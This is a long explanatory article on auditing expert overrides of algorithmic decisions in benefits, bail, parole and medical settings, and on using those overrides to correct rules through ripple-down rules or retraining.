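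A high hit rate can also be a sign that a reviewer is too cautious. A reviewer who overturns 10 refusals and gets 9 right has a hit rate of 90%, but corrects fewer mistakes than one who overturns 70 and gets 42 right. The sample of refusals that reviewers left in place shows how many mistakes they are missing.

### Breaking the result down

The agency should calculate separate hit rates for overturned refusals and overturned grants, because their break-even rates differ. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, a 50% hit rate would be good for overturned refusals but bad for overturned grants.

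It should also separate overrides by reason. For example, half of the 100 overrides might be based on new documents and half on impressions, with the hit rates from the earlier example.

| Ground | Rule was wrong | 95% interval | Above 25%? | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New document | 30 of 50 | 46% to 74% | Yes | Unclear |
| Impression | 10 of 50 | 9% to 31% | Unclear | No |
| All | 40 of 100 | 30% to 50% | Yes | Not shown |

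Overrides based on documents are clearly better than those based on impressions. But if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful approval, the agency still can't be sure that overrides based on impressions do more harm than good. It would have to audit about 250 of them to estimate their hit rate to within 5 percentage points.

Comparing individual reviewers is harder. The sample of 100 contains only about five overrides per reviewer. Even if the panel examined all 800, each reviewer would have 40, and each estimated hit rate would have a margin of error of about 15 points. If all 20 reviewers were equally skilled, with a true rate of 40%, luck alone would typically put the highest at about 55% and the lowest at about 25%. If the agency ranked reviewers on one year of data, it could reward and punish people at random. Three years of data would narrow the margin to about 9 points.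 The agency could also check whether the same people do well in different years, much as the bail study compared each judge's earlier and later cases.

Hit rates for different groups of applicants are easy to misread. Suppose overrides for applicants born abroad have a hit rate of 60%, compared with 35% for everyone else. Reviewers may be especially good at spotting mistakes about these applicants, or they may demand stronger evidence before helping them. In the second case, they will probably also leave more wrong refusals in place for that group, so the agency should also check the refusals that reviewers left in place. It should choose its main comparisons in advance, because about one comparison in 20 will look statistically significant by chance even if the groups don't differ.

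### When nobody can see the right answer

A panel can work out from wage records whether an applicant qualified, but it can't tell whether a jailed defendant would have missed a hearing. D'Amour ran into this problem, called selective labels, as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. When an officer approved a loan that a model would have refused, he could easily check the decision because the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. When an officer refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

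*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections, such as giving more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones, often fail even when the record contains everything the experts used. If officers refuse every applicant of a certain type, there is no approved borrower of that type whose outcome could stand in for theirs.

Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use differences in leniency among decision-makers. Their method, contraction, starts with the most lenient judge, whose cases have the fewest missing outcomes. Suppose this judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000, and 100 of those 800 miss a hearing. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 100 whom the rule rates as riskiest. If 80 of the remaining 800 missed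 a hearing, the rule would have done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

This comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) states more exactly that, among cases with the same recorded facts, which judge gets a case must be unrelated to the unrecorded facts and to the outcome. A court that sends its most dangerous defendants to its strictest judge would violate this condition. The method also can't test release rates above the lenient judge's 90%, and it works less well if the rule would have released many of the 100 people whom that judge jailed. The method would help the benefits agency only if one of its reviewers overturned nearly every refusal.

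### Randomising who sees the recommendation

An organisation can run an experiment instead of relying on differences between judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the randomised bail trial mentioned earlier, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation. The trial was possible because the judge made the final decision in every case, and no court would have let the tool decide by itself.

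An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the figures for 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge made the same decision as the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its output and in 75.5% after seeing it. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, which is another reason not to treat a low override rate as a sign that the tool influenced the judge.

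The method works even though some outcomes are missing. Because the court assigned cases at random, both columns should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail, and researchers can count only the first group. If that group grows by two in every 100 cases, the number of unnecessary cash bails must have fallen by two. Researchers can therefore measure the change in unnecessary cash bails without knowing the total. They can directly observe the opposite error, a signature bond followed by misconduct.

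D’Amour shows that the result depends on two rates that many organisations already track. The acceptance rate is the share of people who get the favourable decision, and the failure rate is the share of all cases in which someone gets it and then misbehaves. If ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary cash bail relative to the opposite error,

change in harm = (1 + ℓ) × change in failure rate − ℓ × change in acceptance rate

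Suppose a tool raises the acceptance rate from 70% to 72% of all cases and the failure rate from 10% to 10.5% of all cases. If both errors are equally bad, harm changes by 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, or one fewer mistake per 100 cases. Stating ℓ, the relative weight given to the two errors, is useful because they often harm different people. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, while an applicant suffers from an unnecessary refusal.

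Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations had no significant effect on the judge's error rate, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Among cases in which the tool recommended cash bail, they also found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at knowing when to reject it.

The most important comparison for overrides is between a judge who can reject the tool's recommendation and the tool deciding alone. The tool never decided alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. When the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge imposed cash bail, they couldn't observe whether the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond. They assumed first that all of these people would have, and then that none would have. Across the whole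 range, the tool would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The judge's overrides therefore seem to have prevented much unnecessary cash bail, even though the recommendations didn't improve the judge's decisions.

Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. The evidence favoured a judge working without the tool if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. It did not favour the tool alone at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

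These are interim results from one county. The analysis scores each decision only by how the person would behave on a signature bond, so it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved on one, even if cash bail would not have prevented the misconduct. It also assumes that a recommendation in one case doesn't change what the judge does in the next.

### Randomly withholding an override

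The most direct test is to have experts record the overrides they want, then carry out a random selection of them and keep the rule's answer in the rest. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups is the effect of the overrides. A retailer could do this with stock orders, since an unsuitable order costs little money and the shop can correct it the following week. Staff must record their choices before they know which will take effect, and they may take less care if they know the software will ignore some of them.

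This would be wrong for most benefit refusals, because the agency would knowingly deny money to people a reviewer believed were entitled to it. It might also be unlawful, because a refusal that the reviewer could not change may count as solely automated. The agency can use the panel's audit to answer the question without harming anyone.

Withholding an override is easier to defend when it would make a decision harsher and nobody knows whether the harshness helps. For example, parole officers in Georgia could propose stricter supervision for people near a boundary, and the agency could randomly apply it to half of them. That would show whether the extra supervision prevents new arrests, which the existing study could not establish. The agency would still need an ethical review and a way to exempt people who seemed dangerous from the random assignment.

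### Testing whether experts know something extra

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test of whether experts have useful private information. It compares cases that look identical in the record:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same recorded facts, or nearly the same.
2. Count the expert's mistakes across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, then count the mistakes again.
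4. Repeat the swapping many times, and see how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

Suppose two benefit applicants have identical records, and a reviewer grants one claim and refuses the other. If the reviewer is guessing, swapping the two decisions should not make them worse on average. If, across many such pairs, the real decisions are better than almost every swapped version, the reviewer must be using information that isn't in the record.

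Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, but leaves out others a doctor might ask about, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return within the same period.

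In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. Fewer than one in 1,000 sets of random swaps would have been as accurate as the doctors' actual decisions. The doctors clearly knew something that the score left out, but applying a simple cut-off to the score would have produced more correct decisions than they made.

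| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors may have admitted so many patients deliberately, because sending a seriously ill person home is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. But the table shows that experts can pass the test and still be less accurate than a rule. They may know something useful about a few patients but make poor use of the ordinary facts about everyone else.

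If the agency's reviewers reach their 40% hit rate by using facts outside the record, they should also pass the test, given enough pairs, even though their overrides make the agency less accurate. Passing is therefore a good reason to find out what the experts know, but not to let them override freely.

Failing the test isn't conclusive either. With only 100 pairs, the doctors' result was not quite statistically significant. Matching also gets harder as the record gets longer, because few people are alike on 200 facts. And the test doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, such as extra supervision that prevents a crime.

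### Effects that change with experience

An audit of overrides in a rule's first year may not describe its third year, because people change how they use a rule as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, and only 51 dealt with this change.

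Comparing four groups of reviewers separates four effects. Suppose that, in the sixth month of a trial, reviewers who have never seen the rule's output decide 80% of cases correctly. Those seeing it for the first time get 86% right, those who have seen it from the start 82%, and those who have just lost access to it 77%.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Seeing it for the first time, against never seeing it | +6 points |
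| Habituation | Always seeing it, against seeing it for the first time | −4 points |
| Global | Always seeing it, against never seeing it | +2 points |
| Skilling | Having just lost it, against never seeing it | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An ordinary trial might report only the gain of 2 points and miss that reviewers had lost most of the original benefit. The skilling effect shows whether they have become worse at working alone. The Polish colonoscopy study could not measure this properly because all of its doctors had used the AI.

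Randomising each case separately, as the court did in Dane County, can give a biased answer if reviewers' habits carry over from one case to the next. A reviewer who sees the rule's output in half of the cases gets less practice with it than one who always sees it, and may also bring new habits to the other half. According to Wang and Baiocchi, an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no sign that one case affected the next, but the researchers acknowledged that their check may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

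Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead, in what they call a stepped double wedge. Some people always see the output and some never do. Others start seeing it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. The design allows all four comparisons, provided nobody retrains the rule during the trial. But it needs a lot of people. With five periods there are ten schedules, so the benefits agency would have an average of only two reviewers on each. A small agency that wants only the global effect would do better to split its reviewers into two groups, one that always sees the output and one that never does.

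### Acting on the results

Before the audit, the agency should decide how it will respond to the results, so that it doesn't look for reasons to ignore unwelcome findings.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Hit rate clearly above break-even, and many wrong refusals left in place | Widen reviewers' authority or give them more time per case |
| One ground works and another doesn't | Keep the first and restrict or remove the second |
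| Hit rate clearly below break-even on every ground, even after training | Withdraw the authority, except to correct recorded facts |
| Interval includes the break-even rate | Leave the authority as it is and audit more cases |
| Reviewers pass the test for extra information but have a low hit rate | Train them to tell decisive facts from weak ones |
| The same mistake by the rule explains many correct overrides | Change the rule |

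If wrongful refusals are three times as bad as wrongful grants, the agency should keep overrides based on documents and audit more of those based on impressions, perhaps requiring a second reviewer to agree in the meantime. If the two errors are equally bad, it should stop accepting overrides based on impressions now.

How the effect of a rule's output changes over time helps the agency choose the right training. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that if the output makes decisions worse at first and better later, staff should practise on realistic cases before using it on real ones, or the designers should make it easier to learn. If the benefit fades, they suggest regular refresher training, or showing the output only where staff are likely to find it useful. They also recommend interviewing staff, because a fading benefit could mean that they have started to accept all of the output or to ignore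 all of it, and those problems need opposite remedies.

If the agency withdraws reviewers' authority, it should still ask them to record what they would have done in a random sample of refusals, and have the panel check those cases. Otherwise, it couldn't tell if the rule had become bad enough for overrides to help again.

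## Using overrides to correct the rule

An override fixes one decision, but the same mistake may affect other people. Suppose the benefits agency refuses 60 applicants a year because their employers paid some wages late, which pushed one month's income over the limit. If reviewers notice and override 25 of these refusals, the other 35 applicants still get no help. Changing the rule could help them as well. The agency shouldn't change the rule after every override, though, because many overrides have causes that a new rule would not fix.

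### Sorting overrides by cause

| Why the reviewer disagreed | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | The wage record includes a job that ended in March | Correct the record, run the rule again and look for the same error in other files |
| One-off fact | A deposit that looks like earnings was a collection by neighbours after a fire | Override this decision, record the fact and leave the rule alone |
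| Recurring pattern the rule misses | Late wages push one month's income over the limit | Write an exception rule, or add the missing fact to the model |
| Disagreement about policy | The reviewer thinks the income limit is too low | Refer the question to whoever sets the policy |

The wrong response to an override can do harm. The cleaner with the outdated wage record needed that record corrected. If the agency had instead made its model more lenient towards everyone with two jobs, it would have paid some people who don't qualify and left the faulty data in place. If the agency lets a reviewer turn a complaint about the income limit into an exception rule, it lets the reviewer change policy without approval.

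Reviewers can usually find a data error by checking the documents. To identify a disagreement about policy, a supervisor can ask whether the reviewer would still object if every fact in the record were correct and complete. Telling a one-off fact from a recurring pattern is harder because it requires looking at other cases. *SynAct* (2026), a paper on correcting language agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks), deals with this by pooling cases before anyone writes a rule. An expert, who may be another model, receives all the evidence at once, identifies recurring failures and counts the cases each one explains. The expert then writes a short set of instructions covering the main failures that a fixed instruction could repair. Reviewers could do something similar at a monthly meeting.

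Sorting an override doesn't show that it was right. A mistaken override calls for feedback to the reviewer rather than a new rule.

### How ripple-down rules work

Ripple-down rules are a method for building a rule base out of experts' corrections. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces them to a medical program at the Garvan Institute in Sydney that added comments to patients' test reports from 1984. The people who maintained it found that experts don't really explain how they reach a conclusion. They justify it, and the justification depends on the context. With ripple-down rules, an expert therefore never has to state a general rule, only how one case differs from another:

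1. The program runs a case through the rules, which form a tree. The last rule on the path whose conditions the case meets gives the answer.
2. If the expert disagrees, the program displays the case that led someone to write that rule. This is the rule's cornerstone case.
3. The expert gives the right answer and picks at least one feature that distinguishes the new case from the cornerstone case.
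4. The program attaches an exception rule, with that feature as its condition, to the rule that gave the wrong answer. If that rule already has exceptions, the program tries the new one only when none of the others applies.
5. The program stores the new case as the cornerstone case of the new rule.

In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule.

### A small tree for the benefits agency

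Suppose the income limit is $1,500 a month, and the agency's lawyers have confirmed that wages count in the month a person earned them. The agency starts by granting the benefit to anyone who passes the residence check, unless last month's income was over the limit. It then uses three applicants' cases to develop the tree.

| Applicant | Income last month | Back pay included | Months with back pay, of the last six | Right answer |
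|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,100 | $0 | 0 | Refuse |
| B | $2,300 | $1,100 | 1 | Grant |
| C | $2,200 | $900 | 5 | Refuse |

A is the cornerstone case for the rule about the limit. That rule also refuses B, whose employer has just paid several months of missing wages. The reviewer overrides the refusal, and the program shows A for comparison. The reviewer picks the condition "income without back pay is $1,500 or less", which is true of B but not of A, and this condition becomes an exception rule.

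The new exception grants the benefit to C, whose income without back pay is $1,300. But C's employer pays overtime a month late every time, so C really does earn about $2,200 in a typical month. The reviewer had been thinking of one-off payments when writing the exception but hadn't said so. The program now displays B, and the reviewer picks "back pay in three or more of the last six months". The tree becomes:

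- **Rule 0:** grant the benefit.
  - **Rule 1, except:** if last month's income was over $1,500, refuse (cornerstone case A).
    - **Rule 2, except:** if income without back pay is $1,500 or less, grant (cornerstone case B).
      - **Rule 3, except:** if there was back pay in three or more of the last six months, refuse (cornerstone case C).

The stored cases stop a correction from undoing an earlier one. Suppose the reviewer had tried to explain C's refusal with "income last month was over $2,000". That is also true of B, so Rule 3 would refuse B again. The program won't accept the rule until the reviewer picks a condition that separates B from C. No rule attached below Rule 2 can affect A, because A doesn't meet Rule 2's condition.

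But this protection is narrow. If B is a cleaner and C is a builder, "works in construction" also separates them, and the program would accept it. The agency would then refuse the next builder who received a single late payment. The agency could reduce this risk by testing each new rule against all its audited decisions. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of slides from the University of New South Wales, lists three versions of the check, which compare the new case with one past case, a selection of past cases or all past cases.

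A later version of the method allows several answers for one case, such as granting the basic benefit and also asking for a payslip, so more stored cases can reach a new rule. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, describe a procedure in which the program shows one stored case, the expert picks a feature that excludes it, and the program drops every other stored case that the same feature excludes. This repeats until no stored case with a different answer fits the new rule. According to Richards, experts usually need to see only two or three cases.

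An agency can also attach exceptions to a learned rule. On *Paul Compton's home page*, Compton, one of the method's inventors, describes using it as a wrapper around another system, whose answer stands unless an exception rule gives a different one. He cites a 2023 credit-risk study in which experts wrote rules for training cases that a model had got wrong because it had too few examples. The benefits agency could wrap its income-risk model in this way, but it would have to recheck the exceptions after each update, because some might correct mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

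### The pathology laboratories

The method has its longest record in chemical pathology, where specialists add comments to blood-test results to help the patient's doctor interpret them. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules*, a 2006 paper by Compton and colleagues, covers 29 months at a large private practice. According to the UNSW slides, the program interpreted 6,302,456 cases using seven of the 20 rule bases that the practice's pathologists had built. The pathologists added 16,558 rules to those seven in 353 hours, or about 77 seconds per rule.

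Those 77 seconds don't include the time it took to notice a problem. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, explains that a pathologist who decides to add a rule has already identified the feature that matters and only has to select it on the screen. Still, the work seems to remain manageable as a rule base grows. As one rule base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) also found that experts kept adding rules for years and could do so quickly regardless of the rule base's size or age.

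The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The slides give an error rate of 0.2%, with 1.3% in brackets, but they put a question mark after the word "error" and don't define either figure. The pathologists added roughly one rule for every 380 cases, or 0.26%, so the lower figure may well reflect how often they corrected a comment. If so, it would miss errors in reports that nobody checked and errors that the pathologist failed to notice. The first group could be large, because laboratories using this software have come to issue over 80% of their patient-specific reports without a person validating them. The figures also don't measure whether the comments improved patients' treatment.

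Most of this evidence comes from the method's developers, and Compton has a small shareholding in Pacific Knowledge Systems, the company behind the laboratory software. The time and rule counts come from the software's logs, so they are probably reliable. They show that busy experts can maintain thousands of rules themselves, but they don't measure whether the rules are correct.

### Limits of exception rules

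An exception applies at only one point in the tree, so experts may have to write the same correction several times. In Richards's example, one rule identifies frogs by their croak and another by their diet of flies. A toad that croaks and eats flies triggers both, so each rule needs its own exception. Commercial versions can copy the expert's correction to every rule that makes the same mistake. Richards doesn't consider repetition a major problem in practice.

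The method also depends on the expert choosing sensible features. Kang and colleagues tested this on three datasets, using programs in place of human experts. When the simulated experts used at least some relevant knowledge to choose features, the resulting rules made about as many errors as those from a standard rule-learning program. When they chose features at random, the rules did worse. The test did not vary whether the simulated experts' answers were right. If an expert gives a wrong answer, the resulting rule will repeat it, and the stored case will block later corrections until someone notices that the case is wrong.

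This risk is probably greater at the benefits agency than in a laboratory where a few specialists look after each rule base. If 20 reviewers can all write exceptions, one lenient reviewer's exception will apply to every reviewer's applicants. Rules can also become outdated. If the income limit rises to $1,600 next April, every rule that mentions $1,500 will be wrong. The agency should write "over the current limit" in the rules and store the amount separately.

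Finally, experts can correct only the mistakes they see. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* aims for a system that requests help when a case is beyond its competence. Richards describes one method, which stores the range of values that each conclusion normally covers and warns the expert when a case falls outside it. If reviewers had seen only back payments below $3,000 under Rule 2, a $40,000 payment would trigger a warning even though it meets the rule's condition.

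### Retraining on overridden decisions

Instead of writing exceptions, an organisation can retrain its model with the latest cases included. Retraining can pick up many weak patterns that no reviewer would notice. But a statistical model has no single part that can be corrected on its own, so retraining can also change the scores of people whose cases had nothing to do with the override.

Exception rules may work better than statistical methods when the training data cover only some of the situations in which the organisation will use the model. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes an IBM project to clean up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules and statistical methods did similarly well on addresses from the area the training data came from, but ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all over India. The appendix suggests this was because the rule writers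 understood what an address should look like.

Retraining also requires a correct answer, or label, for each past case. The easiest option is to use the final decision as the label, including any override. At the benefits agency, with the 40% hit rate used earlier, this would make 1,660 of 10,000 labels wrong. Of these, 480 would be mistaken overrides and 1,180 would be mistakes by the rule that no reviewer corrected. The new model would be trained on those 1,180 mistakes as though a person had confirmed them.

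A model retrained on final decisions can also spread reviewers' mistakes to cases they left alone. Suppose the rule refuses 200 applicants with irregular hours, of whom 60 actually qualify. Reviewers overturn 120 of the refusals out of sympathy, but only 40 of those applicants qualify. In the final decisions, 60% of the group appears to qualify, when the true figure is 30%. If nothing in the record distinguishes these applicants from each other, the retrained model will put each one's risk of being ineligible at 40%. That is below the agency's 50% threshold, so the model will grant the benefit to everyone in a similar group next year.

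| | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule alone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Original rule with overrides | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Model retrained on the final decisions | 0 | 140 | 140 |

The override rate for this group would fall to zero if reviewers looked only at refusals, and managers might conclude that the model had improved. Frank and Bridget, the experimental systems described earlier, face a similar risk because they learn from their users' final decisions.

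### When the override changes the outcome

Labels based on later outcomes avoid copying reviewers' opinions, but they can bias a model if the override affected the outcome. Suppose a parole tool recommends standard supervision for 100 people with similar records. Under standard supervision, police would arrest 60 of them within three years. Parole officers recognise the danger and put all 100 under strict supervision, which reduces the number arrested to 45.

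The retrained tool would estimate a 45% chance of arrest for people with such records. If it recommends strict supervision only above 50%, it will recommend standard supervision for the next 100, and 60 of them will be arrested if officers follow it. Because the overrides worked, the data make these people look less dangerous than they are.

Decisions can also make a prediction come true, as when refusing someone a loan pushes them into the financial trouble that the lender predicted. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated this feedback with two groups. A favourable decision raised the probability of a good outcome by 20%, and an unfavourable one lowered it by 20%. The model began without bias but was repeatedly retrained on the altered outcomes. After about 10,000 steps, its estimates settled at roughly 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. The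 20% effect was assumed, so the simulation shows how the problem develops but not how large it is in real organisations.

The parole agency could reduce the problem by recording the level of supervision each person received and estimating the chance of arrest separately for each level. If officers always chose strict supervision for people with a certain record, the agency would still lack data on how those people do under standard supervision. The randomised trial of stricter supervision suggested earlier could provide some of that data.

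The benefits agency has an easier task, because whether someone met the income limit in May doesn't depend on whether the agency paid them in June. It would face the same difficulty as the parole agency if it tried to predict how long applicants would stay out of work, since the benefit could affect that.

### Checking a correction before adopting it

The agency should take its training labels from outcomes that the decision couldn't have changed, or from the blind panel that audits its overrides, but not from the overrides themselves. Because the agency samples some kinds of decision more heavily than others, it should weight the panel's files so that the model learns from a representative mixture of cases. If it audits 100 of 800 overrides, each audited override should count as eight in training.

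The agency also needs audited cases that nobody has used to write an exception or fit the model. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, explains that recommender systems get feedback only on the items they show. Adding that feedback to the training data makes the data less representative, and adding it to the test data biases the evaluation. Similarly, if the agency tests a new model only on cases that reviewers chose to override, it won't discover any harm to applicants whose decisions used to be correct.

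A random test sample may contain too few relevant cases. If late wages cause 60 wrong refusals among 10,000 applications, a sample of 300 would include only about two. The agency should draw an extra sample of refused applicants with back pay. If the proposed exception would turn 40 of those refusals into grants, and the panel finds that 34 of the 40 were wrong, the exception's hit rate is 85%. The agency can compare this with the break-even rate, as it would for a reviewer's overrides. The agency should also test the exception on ordinary cases, in case it affects people it was not meant for.

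*RIMRULE* (2026), another paper on language agents, includes a weaker check. A program compares a failed attempt at a task with a correct one, identifies the cause of the failure and writes a short "if–then" rule without details specific to that task. It keeps the rule only if adding it improves the result on the same task. This is a useful first filter because it removes rules that don't fix the original mistake. But an agency that used only this check would accept "works in construction" as an explanation of C's refusal.

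Experts can give feedback on a learned rule's conditions as well as its answers. *Case Study* describes a pilot that used rules learned from patient data to predict which intensive-care patients would be readmitted. Physicians gave feedback on the rules, and the updated model could leave out conditions they considered clinically irrelevant without predicting less well. This is encouraging, but it was only a pilot, and a condition that looks irrelevant to an expert may still carry useful information. The agency should test such changes on unseen cases too.

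Someone other than the reviewer who made the override should approve any change to the rule. The reviewer is likely to favour a rule that confirms their own decision, and may be thinking mainly of one sympathetic applicant. The approver should see the original case, the proposed condition, the test results and the number of past decisions that would change, broken down by group. If the proposal is really about policy, the approver should pass it to the body that sets the policy.

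The approver should also watch for rules that keep collecting exceptions. If Rule 1 had 30 exceptions for different kinds of irregular pay, the agency would probably do better to replace last month's income with an average over several months. It could then run the stored cases through the simpler rule to find any earlier corrections that had been lost.
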